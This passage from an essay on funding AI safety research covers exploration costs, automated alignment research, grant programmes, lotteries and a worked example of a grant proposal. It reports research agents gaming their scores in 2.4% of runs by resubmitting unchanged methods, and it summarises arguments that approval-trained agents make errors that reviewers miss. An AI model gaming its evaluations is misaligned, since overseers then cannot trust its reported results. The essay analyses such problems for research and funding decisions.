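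Cutting the cost of exploration raises the scores of long shots most, because Weitzman's formula divides the cost by the chance of success. If each of the two explorations cost $100,000 instead of $400,000, the safer one's score would rise from $200,000 to $800,000, and the riskier one's from $1 million to $4 million.

Faster research can also help long shots. If AI halved the time that both projects in the first example took, the ranking would flip at three and a half years instead of seven. But AI that speeds up safety research probably speeds up other AI research too. If that also halved the time left before the deadline, the two effects would cancel out.

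This is partly why some people saw the Riemann proof as bad news for safety. They argued that models that could make such leaps in mathematics would soon make them in AI research. Snider agrees that time is short but does not think the proof makes catastrophe more likely. He thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act on its own across much of the real world.

The best evidence that AI can do safety research comes from problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people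 with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them. They cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

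An earlier experiment shows why a funder should still be careful with such scores. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0% meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant the student reached its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people reached 23% in seven days, and nine Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains later disappeared in production.

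### Safety work that is hard to check

Much safety research has no reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing this work to AI could lead people to trust a dangerous system, even if the AI doing the research has no hidden motives. Their main examples of such work are deciding whether a test measures what people care about, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Humans also make mistakes at these tasks, but developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the agents' remaining mistakes tend to be ones people miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake thousands of times, which would look like agreement.

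Suppose agents produce 1,000 proposed results, of which ten are right. A proof checker would accept only those ten. Reviewers who are fooled by one wrong result in ten would accept the ten right results and about 99 wrong ones. Producing results with less effort does not help if people cannot tell which are right, and it adds to the reviewers' work.

Resolution hopes that theory will provide better filters, since researchers can check an idea against both proofs and experiments. It is not confident that this will work in time. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped write the warning by Bowkis's group. But even with a proof, Lean can only confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definition of "safe" covers what people are afraid of. Resolution suspects that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

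People who are more hopeful about automation draw a similar line. Anthropic thinks automated research is already practical where outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups the design of measures with conceptual research, because automating it needs different abilities from running experiments. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) would give AI the tasks whose results anyone can measure, and leave people to build new measures and interpret surprises.

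If this is right, the next researcher may add more by choosing a proxy task, or by working on a question that nobody can yet turn into one, because agents can increasingly do well-defined proxy tasks themselves. That would strengthen the case for some exploratory work, though not for work that nobody could ever check. Funders also could not safely hand their own job to AI, because dividing resources between research directions is among the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

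### What safety funders do

Public funders mostly ask for some theory of impact. AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants refine their theories of change before experts reviewed the full proposals. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants. By then, funders including OpenAI and Microsoft had brought the total available to £27 million. The projects range from the economics of incentives to a physics-inspired way of training networks.

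Helping applicants with their theory of change is a sensible compromise. It keeps a good idea from being rejected merely because its inventor explains it badly, but it cannot help ideas already rejected at the first stage for seeming irrelevant. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so rejected applicants may have to look elsewhere.

The Challenge Fund, another AISI programme, is stricter. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund asks applicants for "clear pathways to impact" and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money if a project stalls, but it suits work whose steps researchers can plan in advance. A researcher who makes a surprising discovery in month four may have to choose between pursuing it and getting paid.

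Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, uses a short first application. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks, so suggesting a strange idea took little effort. The funder welcomed early-stage research that might eventually help people predict how AI systems will behave. However, it set a high bar for entirely new "moonshots" and acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew.

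In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed four times that budget to Resolution, whose theoretical bets could all fail. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The process took six weeks from the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving will learn from these conditions whether Resolution can grow, but not whether its theories are good.

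### Lotteries and changes of direction

Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, has argued for choosing some grants by lottery, including in *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2019). Reviewers judge an idea by what their field currently believes, so a field that relies on them entirely will keep rejecting the same unorthodox ideas. A lottery gives those ideas some chance. It also saves the effort of ranking proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the bad proposals, may fund the obvious winners directly, and choose among the rest at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013.

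If AISI had used a partial lottery for its 101 shortlisted proposals, it might have funded the best 30 directly and drawn another 30 at random from the remainder. Because chance alone would have decided which proposals in the draw were funded, AISI could have followed both the winners and the losers to learn what its grants achieved, which is evidence that funders badly lack. But a safety funder would have to remove any proposal likely to do harm before the draw, and unorthodox proposals may be the hardest to screen.

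A funder can also let researchers change course after they have won a grant. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that such changes are common, often after a failure or a chance discovery. One researcher compared funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and jeeps, which can explore. The interviews do not show that more flexible funding produces better research. Coburn suggests that funders test this by comparing ordinary grants with grants that encourage people to "follow the story". Until someone does, a funder who wants researchers to follow surprises should at least make sure the renewal panel knows.

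### Questions for a proposal with no foreseeable use

Suppose a researcher has noticed that three language models from different companies sometimes "blink". In the middle of a long text, most of their active features fall silent for a single word and then return. She wants $400,000 to study this for two years and cannot say what the results would be good for. A funder could ask:

1. Has anyone seen the effect with a different method? No. She used the same autoencoder software on all three models, so the software may be causing the blinks.
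2. What would people understand if the work succeeded? Perhaps how a model keeps track of a long text.
3. What could three months show, and would a good but slow idea survive? She could look for blinks with a second tool and try to predict where the next one will occur. If they are real but unpredictable, she gets three more months.
4. What harm could it do? If blinks turn out to be wasted computation, developers might remove them and get faster models. She agrees to discuss this with the funder before she publishes.
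5. Which parts could AI agents do? They could search fifty more models cheaply, because anyone can check a sighting. She would still have to work out what the blinks mean.
6. Would the work happen anyway? Probably not, as no company has shown an interest.
7. May she change direction? Yes, if she explains why.

The funder cannot estimate *V*, but she can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the grant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the blinks lead to something important, and a 50% chance that this comes in time. The full grant breaks even if the result would be worth $80 million. If the funder starts with a $40,000 trial as reliable as the 80% trial above, the figure falls to about $29 million. A funder who finds that value plausible should pay for the trial and hold back the other $360,000 until she has looked at the blinks with the second tool.
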